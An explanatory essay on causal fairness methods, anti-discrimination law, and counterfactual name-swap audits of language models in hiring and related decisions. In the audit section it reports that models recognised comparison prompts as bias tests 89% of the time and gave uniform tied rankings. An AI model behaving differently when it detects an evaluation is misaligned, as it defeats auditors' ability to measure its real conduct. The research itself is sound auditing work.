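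Andrews and Didelez give bounds on the direct effect that don't require the cross-world assumption, for cases where all the variables have two values. Among the younger applicants in the earlier shortlisting example, 20% of the women had long experience and the direct effect of sex was 5 percentage points. Without the cross-world assumption, the same data allow any direct effect from −23 to +17 points. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because it doesn't come from sampling error. Even if the analyst knew the total effect exactly, they couldn't tell whether the company's direct use of sex favours men or women.

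### Hidden common causes

A more familiar problem is an unrecorded common cause of the mediator and the outcome, like the applicants' drive in the previous section. The linear example shows how large the error can be. Without the projects, the true direct effect is 1 and the true indirect effect is 3. Now add drive, $U$, which is equally common in both sexes:

$$M = 2X + U + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = X + 1.5M + dU + \varepsilon_Y.$$

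As before, women have more drive on average than men with the same number of unbroken years. If $U$ and $\varepsilon_M$ are normally distributed with the same variance, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $M$ gives a direct effect of $1 - d$ and an indirect effect of $3 + d$.

| Effect of drive on the score, $d$ | Estimated direct effect | Estimated indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
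| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

The total is always right, but the company appears to ignore sex when $d = 1$ and to penalise men when $d = 2$.

The same risk exists in real analyses. Nabi and Shpitser studied reoffending in the Broward County data, treating prior convictions as an acceptable mediator. They estimated that changing a defendant's race from white to Black would multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct path. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods could raise both prior convictions and later arrests, in which case the 1.3 would be wrong by an unknown amount.

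The best remedy is to record the hidden cause or find good proxies for it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four ways to use proxies to estimate the effect through a later mediator alone, such as the effect of sex on the score that passes only through projects. These methods need their own assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden cause.

Failing that, Nabi and Shpitser suggest finding a wider set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. In their construction-hiring example, a hidden common cause of the number of children and the hiring decision makes the direct effect impossible to estimate. The combined effect of the direct path and all paths through the number of children can still be estimated, and it may be more useful anyway, since they regard all of those paths as unfair. If only the direct path were unfair, the combined effect would give an upper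 limit on the size of the direct effect, provided that the effects along all the paths had the same sign.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When no such combination is available, the analyst can assume a maximum strength for the hidden confounding and calculate the range of effects it allows. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) does this for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. A parameter $\Gamma$ sets the maximum strength, and $\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. If an applicant pool has equal numbers of men and women at each age, $\Gamma = 2$ allows a hidden trait to be up to a third more or less common among men than among all applicants of the same age.

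Schröder and colleagues rewrite each nested quantity as a part that the data identify and parts that involve changing the attribute only once. They find the largest and smallest values of those parts that $\Gamma$ permits, then combine them into bounds on the effect. They also train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case effect within a chosen limit.

They tested this on synthetic data with a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome. An ordinary predictor had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. A network trained for fairness on the assumption of no hidden confounding had one between 0.05 and 0.06, and their own network reduced this to between 0.00 and 0.01. These are averages over five runs, and the second result varied a lot between runs. Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from the ordinary fairness training, which moved the bounds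 from −0.25 and −0.14 to −0.04 and −0.02. The new method moved them to −0.02 and −0.01.

The framework covers hidden causes that the attribute shares with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. It doesn't cover a hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome, so it wouldn't solve the company analyst's problem with drive. Someone also has to choose $\Gamma$, and the bounds are sure to contain the true effect only if that value is large enough.

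Sensitivity analysis is most persuasive when a conclusion holds under a wide range of assumptions. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) estimates a direct effect of sex of 0.204 in a test case with a forbidden direct path. Its audit rule classifies any effect above 0.05 as non-compliant. As the assumed strength of hidden confounding rises from 0 to 1.5 on the paper's scale, the lower bound on the effect never falls below 0.172. To dispute the finding, an auditor would have to argue for hidden confounding stronger than any tested.

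## Which causal paths count as discrimination, and who decides?

Since the mathematics leaves open which paths are unfair, two people who judge the paths differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same numbers.

Kilbertus and colleagues name two judgements an analyst can make about a variable that the protected attribute affects. A variable is resolving if the analyst accepts the attribute's influence through it as non-discriminatory, as many people would accept department choice in the Berkeley case. A proxy is a measurable variable, such as a name, that correlates strongly with the attribute and the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. The analyst chooses both labels, so nothing in the causal diagram distinguishes a resolving variable from a proxy.

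The labels also come with different defaults for paths that nobody has labelled. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. If sex affects people's hobbies and nobody has labelled hobbies as a resolving variable or a proxy, a sceptic will object to a score that uses them and a benevolent analyst won't.

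### One postcode, two verdicts

Suppose a company hires on a skills test, $T$. Race, $A$, is 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants, and $P$ is 1 for postcodes with well-funded schools. Three-quarters of the white applicants and one-quarter of the Black applicants live in such postcodes, and the test results follow

$$T = 4A + 6P + \varepsilon.$$

White applicants score 7 points more on the test on average. Postcode accounts for $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ of those points, and other paths from race to the test score account for the remaining 4.

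A benevolent analyst who calls postcode a proxy will want a score that stays the same if we set $P$ to a different value. The procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues gives $T - 6P$, which leaves a gap of 4 points. Withholding the postcode would not work, because the test result already reflects it. A sceptic who calls postcode a resolving variable will instead use $T - 4A$, which removes those 4 points and leaves the 3 that the benevolent analyst removed.

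A causal path through an applicant's postcode could reasonably be labelled fair or unfair. A hospital that needs staff within half an hour's reach has some reason to care where applicants live, but a company hiring for remote work has much less. In the United States, postcodes also reflect a history of segregation, including redlining (lenders' refusal to lend in Black neighbourhoods). An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in hiring.

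Whether a causal path through education counts as discrimination is just as debatable. In *PopResume*, a dataset for auditing résumé screeners, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) classify education and work experience as job-relevant and names and addresses as proxies, though they say other classifications are possible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected a power company's high-school diploma requirement because the company had not shown that it was related to job performance. The same requirement could be sensible for a different job.

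People don't always object to the direct path. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that considers race directly, as affirmative action, but tries to stop race from also affecting its decisions by way of culturally biased tests. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so American colleges can no longer make that choice freely.

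### How the paths correspond to US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these attributes, and roughly corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a group, and roughly corresponds to the indirect effect. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the indirect effect into a business-necessity path and a proxy path.

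Disparate treatment corresponds only loosely to a direct causal effect. It usually depends on motive, so an employer who screens by postcode in order to exclude Black applicants commits it even if the whole effect of race is indirect. Title VII also covers cases where sex was one "motivating factor" among several. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) cites that clause to argue that Pearl's direct effect is at best an incomplete account of what the statute prohibits.

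A disparate-impact case typically starts from raw selection rates, which include spurious effects. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In the earlier shortlisting example, the women's rate of 0.368 was 68% of the men's. If the model treated the women as men, their rate would rise to 0.418, still only 77% of the men's. Part of the remaining gap is the spurious effect of age.

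The business necessity defence also applies to a practice, not to a causal path. A plaintiff can defeat it by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose. A path-specific effect estimated for the employer's existing test does not show whether such an alternative exists.

### US policy and litigation in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient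 or helpful for a valid business purpose. It would also presume that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related. Under this reading, many contested mediators become acceptable, even though the measured effects are the same.

The office also proposed a "robust causality requirement", under which plaintiffs must show that the practice itself, rather than external factors or other practices, caused the disparity. A causal decomposition could help plaintiffs by showing that a screening model's use of postcode produced most of a gap, or defendants by showing that most of the gap was already present in the applicant pool.

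The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October 2026 it also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). Other agencies have dropped disparate impact from their own civil-rights enforcement, including the Education Department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026) and the health department (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

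Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and these steps don't repeal that law. The best-known case on automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on this theory that the agencies are abandoning. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed against Workday as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

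### European law

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and it doesn't require a hostile motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This justification serves the same purpose as business necessity, and a rule that is merely convenient does not meet it.

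Direct and indirect discrimination in law do not match direct and indirect effects as closely as their names suggest. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In a causal diagram, pregnancy would be a mediator, so if an employer rejected every pregnant applicant and otherwise ignored sex, the direct effect of sex on hiring would be zero.

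The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and employers must assign people to oversee the system and tell applicants about its use. None of these duties specifies which mediators are acceptable. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This matters because nobody can estimate the effect of an unrecorded attribute. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

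### Are race and sex separate causes?

All these classifications assume that an analyst can separate the protected attribute from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute this. Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a distinct mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race violate this assumption, because many of their supposed effects are part of what sex and race are.

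Suppose we want the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome, excluding any effect through attending Mass or believing in the resurrection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it is unclear what "Catholic" would mean without those practices and beliefs, which help make Catholicism what it is. They take the same view of sex and department choice at Berkeley. Men apply to mathematics more often than women do, and people associate the subject with men. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, both facts are part of the social meaning of sex, not separate consequences of it.

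They argue for this account by comparing sex with having attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but no society needs a special law against it, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Sex does have such significance, which is why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. Isolating "sex on its own" removes that significance, and with it the reason to worry about the direct effect.

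Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter could describe a Catholic candidate who never attends Mass and see how employers respond. Their objection is that such comparisons may not measure the effect of being Catholic. This is a more serious problem for the standard fairness model, which needs a boundary between the attribute and its mediators.

Courts also have to draw this boundary. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court asked whether an employer who fired a gay man would have kept him if his sex had been different. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* to argue that metaphysics alone can't determine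 what to hold fixed in the comparison.

### Replies to the objection

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin respond by studying the effect of perceived race. An employer forms an impression of an applicant's race when reading the file, and we can ask how a different impression would have changed the decision. This avoids having to imagine the applicant being born a different race. However, the applicant's schooling and work history come before the employer's impression, so the analyst holds them fixed and can't measure the effect of race through them. Mossé and colleagues add that perceptions are entangled too, since an employer who perceives the applicant's race differently may also view the same university or address differently.

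The philosopher Naftali Weinberger treats names and similar features as signals of race that an experimenter can change without changing race itself. This justifies a narrow experiment on names. But to answer the objection fully, he would have to treat everything entangled with race as a signal, including neighbourhood and social status. Mossé and colleagues argue that race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

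The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", each of which a researcher can study separately. This approach keeps the social elements of race but gives up on a single effect of race. Mossé and colleagues try to recover a single effect by treating race as a higher-level description of many detailed attributes, as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those attributes. This works well only if different changes have similar effects, and changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect as changing "Harvard" to "Howard".

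Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that an effect of race doesn't have to hold everything else equal. A researcher could compare a prosecutor's responses to a Black and a white arrestee from the same neighbourhood, or let neighbourhood and prior record vary with race as they do in society, and both comparisons would be causal. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He found no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but a clear one when those traits varied with ethnicity. Letting traits vary captures more of what makes race a social category. But it also combines the prosecutor's response to race with their response to the arrestee's record, and a business-necessity defence needs the two separated.

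Imai and Jiang avoid the dispute by considering the effects of the decision instead of the effects of race. Under their standard, a judge should detain people at the same rate across races if detention would affect them in the same way. For instance, the rate should be equal among those who would commit no crime whether detained or released. This standard doesn't require imagining a change in a person's race, but nobody can directly observe how the same person would behave under both decisions.

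### Can causal constraints harm the people they protect?

Nilforoshan and colleagues criticise both kinds of standard. They simulated a college choosing among 100,000 applicants, where one racial group had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test scores, and valued both graduation and diversity. For each causal fairness rule they tested, some other policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group than the best policy that obeyed the rule. They also prove that most of the rules, including counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and Imai and Jiang's standard, have this problem in almost every possible population.

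In the simulation, counterfactual and path-specific fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. The rule requires the highest chance of admission any applicant has to equal the average chance that applicant would have had as a member of the other group, over all the test scores they might then have got. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if every score was possible, everyone in the other group must have that same chance, and applying the rule again extends it to everyone else. Adding age, which race doesn't affect, would let the college select by age but still not by test score.

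The lottery result holds only if fairness is required for every combination of race and test score and the effect of race on scores is unpredictable. If race shifted everyone's score by the same amount, the college could use a different cut-off for each group and still satisfy the rule. For the same reason, the result does not apply to the linear résumé model in the previous section. It also does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's rule, which limits only an average effect, although Nilforoshan and colleagues find that policies under such rules are still typically worse than some alternative.

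That broader result is harder to avoid, but it doesn't show how much worse the policies are, and in some populations the difference could be small. It also assumes that everyone judges policies by graduation and diversity and disagrees only about how much diversity matters. Someone who thinks it wrong to treat applicants differently by race might prefer a policy that avoids this, even if fewer students graduate. The better policies may require such treatment, because they can set a separate admissions threshold for each racial group, which US law now largely bars colleges from doing.

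The theorems apply to imposing a causal rule on decisions, not to measuring effects. A company could find that postcode adds 3 points to a racial gap, decide that the job doesn't justify it, and then compare possible corrections by how many applicants from each group each correction would help or exclude.

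## What changes when the decision-maker is a language model?

The definitions of direct, indirect and spurious effects apply to a language model as they do to a recruiter or a judge. But a researcher studying a language model can draw the causal diagram at three levels: facts about people, the text the model receives, and the activations inside the model. The word "mediator" means something different at each level, so a result from one level may not hold at another.

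### Experience and first names at each level

For the company that uses a model to score résumés, a causal diagram of the applicants shows sex affecting both experience and first name, since most parents choose a name to suit the child's sex. Both are therefore mediators, with experience usually on a business-necessity path and the name on a proxy path.

In a diagram of the text, the variables are features of the words. If an auditor replaces "Emily" with "James" and changes nothing else, the name is the treatment, the variable whose effect the experiment measures. A line about eight years of nursing is the same in both versions, so it can't mediate that effect. But when applicants write their own résumés, wording can mediate the effect of gender. For example, women might describe the same eight years more modestly, and the model might score modest descriptions lower.

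Inside the model, the mediators are parts of the network that the analyst chooses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the options, which include single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), whole layers, and weighted combinations of neurons. For example, if a model refuses a request that mentions a demographic group, an analyst might test whether the refusal depends on an internal representation of toxicity or just on the mention of the group.

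Experience could become a mediator again at this level. The model might compute a lower internal estimate of seniority for Emily than for James, even though both have eight years of nursing experience. Similarly, *Text as Causal Mediators* (Keith, Rice and O'Connor, 2021) suggests that a judge who perceives a lawyer as a woman may hear her language as more feminine than identical language from a man.

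| Level | A mediator is | What a study can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| People | A fact about the applicant, such as years of experience | How much of a gap between real groups comes from their different careers |
| Text | A feature of the wording, such as modesty | Whether changing particular words changes the output |
| Activations | A part of the network, such as an attention head | Which computations carry the effect of those words |

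Some studies combine levels, as when a model generates an applicant and the facts about that person come from its text. To track this, Plečko adds a switch to the standard fairness model, with arrows to all the other variables. The switch determines whether each variable comes from real survey data or from the language model. An analyst can then see how the direct effect changes when the model generates only the outcome, or the mediators as well. The method doesn't explicitly cover inferences against the direction of the arrows, such as guessing someone's sex from their salary.

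### What is easier than with a human decision-maker

Keith and colleagues' main example is interruptions at the US Supreme Court. They ask whether a justice interrupts female lawyers because they are women or because of what they say and how they say it. Nobody can rerun an oral argument with a different lawyer, so they propose a way to estimate the effects from transcripts.

An auditor can rerun a language model on an edited résumé, which makes some of the earlier assumptions unnecessary. The $x$-specific direct effect for women requires the score each woman would get if she had her own career but were treated as a man. With a human recruiter, an analyst has to estimate that score from men with similar careers, which requires the cross-world assumption. With a language model, the auditor can put a man's name on each woman's actual résumé and record the score, provided that changing the name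 is an adequate stand-in for being treated as a man. The indirect effect is no easier to estimate than with a human recruiter, because it requires the résumé each woman would have had as a man.

The auditor can also ask the same question many times. A recruiter who saw a résumé twice might remember it, but a model starts fresh each time unless the developer has given it memory. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, and collected 50 answers for each combination. With that many answers, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about 7 percentage points, and collecting more would reduce it.

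Collecting more answers about one résumé doesn't show how the model treats other résumés, and at temperature zero, extra answers add no information. Some models let the auditor read the probability of each answer directly, which reveals changes that can't be seen in the answers, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

### What is harder

The software used in Broward County took in a fixed list of facts about each defendant. A language model screening a résumé reads free text, and may respond to things in it that nobody thought to record as variables.

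Keith and colleagues show how quickly possible confounders accumulate. They compare two lawyers who both hedge, using phrases such as "I don't think so". Justice Scalia interrupts the woman but not the man. The woman also stumbles over her words and speaks for longer, Scalia had interrupted her just before, and her case concerns a different area of law. An analyst who recorded only hedging would miss these differences and might attribute the interruption to her sex. With a language model, the analyst also lacks a good account of what usually influences its decisions.

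Software can extract features from text, but it makes mistakes. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to adjust for confounding, notes that language software shows racial and gender disparities, and that nobody knows how these errors affect causal estimates. For instance, if a program recognised leadership less reliably in women's résumés, it would distort the analyst's comparison between women and men.

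Even a small edit to a prompt changes several things at once. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it gave a different answer to 14.1%. Most of the first figure may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording. But these rates don't show whether the changes favour one gender, and a model could change equally many answers in both tests while favouring one gender only in the first. When Yang and colleagues tested for direction in a different task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies, they found clear gender bias.

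### One formula with two meanings

An analyst can have a language model compress each text into a set of numbers and adjust for those, instead of listing features by hand. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, trained the model to keep the information that helps predict the treatment and the outcome. They used this method to study whether including a theorem helps a computer science paper get accepted to a conference, and whether a gender label affects a Reddit comment's score.

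In the first case, the text stands in for a confounder. Technical subjects call for theorems and may also have different acceptance rates. In the second, the text is a mediator, because an author's gender may affect what they write. With $T$ for the treatment and $Z$ for the relevant content of the text, Veitch and colleagues use the same formula for both:

$$E\big[\,E[Y \mid Z, T=1] - E[Y \mid Z, T=0] \;\big|\; T=1\,\big].$$

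The result is the total effect of a theorem on the papers that have one if $Z$ is a confounder, and the natural direct effect of the label if $Z$ is a mediator. As with experience earlier, we can't tell from the data which it is.

Among 11,778 papers, those with a theorem were 21 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and adjusting for the abstract reduced this to 16 or 18 points, depending on the estimator. On a Reddit forum about the dating site OkCupid, the gap between comments labelled male and female was −0.18 on a logarithmic scale. The direct effect was −0.10 (standard error 0.04) by one estimator and −0.15 (standard error 0.05) by the other. These estimates assume that the compressed text contains everything relevant, which is hard to check because nobody can easily read it.

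### Is pretraining a confounder?

Several papers on reducing bias in language models describe pretraining as a hidden confounder. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, draw the diagram $Q \leftarrow U \to A$, where $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, and $U$ is the bias the model absorbed in training. *Causal Prompting* (2024) uses the same causal structure, and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) also assumes a hidden confounder.

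The arrow from $U$ to $A$ is reasonable, but the arrow from $U$ to $Q$ is not, at least in an audit. The auditor writes the question, and the model's training has no influence on whether the résumé says Emily or James. Both versions also go to the same model, with the same weights $\theta$, so pretraining doesn't differ between them. Sending a prompt $q$ is already an intervention:

$$P(Y \mid do(\text{prompt} = q), \theta) = P(Y \mid \text{prompt} = q, \theta).$$

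Pretraining can still explain why the name affects the model's output, and a model trained on different text might not show this effect. Similarly, a judge's upbringing may explain why he is harsher to women, but it doesn't confound an experiment in which he reads the same file under two randomly assigned names.

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for an actress's middle name and drew five answers, of which three were "Jaret" and two were "Marie", the correct name. Their method estimates that the question has a larger causal effect on "Marie" than on "Jaret". But the effect of sending that question to that model is the distribution of answers it gives, and "Jaret" was the more common answer. The method adjusts the answers by varying the background information supplied with the question. Zhao and colleagues report that this improves accuracy, which is useful, but it doesn't show that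 pretraining was a confounder.

The training text needs a separate causal diagram from the people it describes, because an arrow that belongs in one diagram may not belong in the other. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) attribute the link between "CEO" and men in the training text to selection: some combinations of gender and occupation are more likely to appear than others. They reject both a direct causal link and a common cause. In a diagram of people, however, sex may well affect occupation.

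### When confounding returns

Confounding returns when the prompts come from real users. In the earlier shortlisting example, 4.4 points of the gap were spurious because the men who applied were older. An auditor who wrote the résumés could remove that part by giving both sexes the same ages. When a single model screens real applications, age is the confounder, and pretraining is still the same for every applicant.

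*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 1,265 published news articles to test whether positive or negative sentiment towards a topic affects whether a reader labels an article left, centre or right. An article's topic can confound this relationship by affecting both sentiment and label, so Chatterjee adjusted for it. In three of nine groups of topics, sentiment had a significant effect on the labels from a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for this task. It had no significant effect on the labels from human experts. The outlet that published an article could also affect both its sentiment and its label, but the analysis doesn't model this. With language models, an experimenter could avoid this problem by changing the sentiment in each article and asking for a new label.

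A different problem arises when a word stands for a wider social attribute. Leavitt discusses a French experiment that compared job applications from Muslims and Christians, all of Senegalese origin. The design treats origin as a confounder, but the French public debate mostly compares Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin. If the categories are understood that way, origin is part of what they mean. When an auditor adds "Muslim" to a prompt, nothing confounds the effect of the word, but that effect may not be the same as the effect of being Muslim.

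A language model infers details that the prompt doesn't state, which complicates the analysis. When Gui and Toubia raised a product's price in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini also inferred that the customer had paid more last time. Gui and Toubia call this confounding, which is right for a question about shoppers, since today's price can't change what someone paid last week. But in a diagram of the model's processing, the inferred past price is a mediator, because the new prompt caused it.

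Pretraining can be a confounder when a comparison involves more than one model. Suppose one company has 80 male and 20 female applicants and uses a model that gives everyone 70 points. A second company has 20 male and 80 female applicants and uses a model that gives everyone 60. Across both companies, men average 68 points and women 62, although neither model uses sex. The same confounding can occur if a developer updates a model halfway through an audit, a risk that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises for psychology experiments. Gui and Toubia avoided it by using one dated snapshot of GPT-4o-mini throughout.

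### A direct effect depends on the list of mediators

A direct effect is whatever remains after the analyst accounts for the chosen mediators. In the earlier linear example, being a man added 8 points to the score in total. With unbroken years of employment as the only mediator, the direct effect is 3 points. Adding the number of projects as a second mediator reduces it to 1. If the model also gives credit for captaining a football team, and nobody recorded that, the last point might come from that credit rather than from the model's use of sex itself. For this reason, Keith and colleagues warn against treating a natural direct effect as a measure of bias, and recommend mediators that are interesting in their own right.

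The list of mediators can differ even within one paper. Exercise is a mediator in Plečko's analysis of diabetes but not in the analysis of marijuana use, where the only mediators are education and income. Any effect of race through exercise therefore counts as indirect for diabetes and direct for marijuana use. An audit that changes only a name holds all other text fixed, so its "direct effect" differs from both and includes the effect of anything the model infers from the name.

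When the mediator is a part of the model itself, the direct share of a name's effect can take almost any value, depending on which part is chosen. If the mediator is a single neuron, nearly all of the effect will usually be direct. If it is the complete output of one layer, at every position in the text, the direct effect on the next token is zero, because the name can affect that token only through that layer.

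## Does changing a name or a stated race in the prompt isolate its effect?

To test whether a language model treats groups differently, auditors usually write counterfactual prompts, copies of a prompt in which only the words signalling the protected attribute change. For the names Emily and James and a set of $R$ résumés, the comparison estimates

$$\tau = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(E[Y \mid do(\text{prompt} = r_{\text{Emily}})] - E[Y \mid do(\text{prompt} = r_{\text{James}})]\Big).$$

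If every résumé appears under both names, nothing confounds the comparison. But $\tau$ is only the effect of these two names in these résumés, with these instructions, on this model. To call it the effect of the applicant's sex, the auditor has to assume that the names signal nothing but sex and that other signals of sex would have the same effect.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *AgentFairBench*, a set of such tests for hiring, lending and medical triage. They say they change only a "surface proxy for perceived demographics", and they don't claim to measure counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

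### Recent audits

The design comes from experiments on employers. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, signalled gender in two ways. One set of prompts used 25 common women's names and 25 common men's names. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". They combined every name with 120 real résumés and asked seven models whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and how much to pay. (GPT-4 saw only the pronouns, to save money.)

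Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they mostly rated the women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, by under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries. These are old models, so current ones may not behave the same way. A more lasting lesson is that the results depended on whether names or pronouns signaled gender. For Mistral and the smallest LLaMA 2 model, the gender difference in the share of above-average pay offers was about twice as large with pronouns as with names.

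Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage, and gave every profile 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other names was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

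The ranking test nearly failed for a different reason. When four applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models ranked them as tied every time, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked what even these hobby and neighbourhood comparisons were for, the models described them as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties therefore can't show whether race affects the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran had to rely on a disguised version, in which the four applicants had different qualifications and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

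Their audit also shows how confounding can return when not every application appears under every name. In a smaller test with reworded instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But application quality was a confounder, because the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Comparing names on the same applications shrank the difference to 0.01.

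Random variation can look like bias too. Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In an earlier draft, they compared the range of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and concluded from a ratio of about 2.4 that the disparity was substantial. But six random draws have a larger range on average than two, and for normally distributed noise the expected ratio is 2.25 even when names have no effect. With a corrected statistical test, they found a small effect in four of the hiring tests, where white men's names scored lowest.

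### What else a name signals

A name can signal class, age, religion and migration background as well as race and sex. If an auditor changes Linda to Liam, for instance, the person will seem decades younger as well as male.

Class is especially hard to separate from race. S. Michael Gaddis found in 2017 that Americans were more likely to recognise names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which were popular with less educated Black mothers, as Black than names like Jalen and Nia, which were popular with highly educated ones. An auditor who picks the most recognisably Black names will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. The French hiring experiment discussed earlier had the same problem with religion and migration, so all its applicants were of Senegalese origin. In India, surnames can signal caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that when models invented names for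 people in various occupations, they used surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes less often than other surnames.

Language models can associate names with social class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their benchmark suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and some also inferred a social class that varied with race. A gap between Black and white names in this benchmark could therefore be a response to class.

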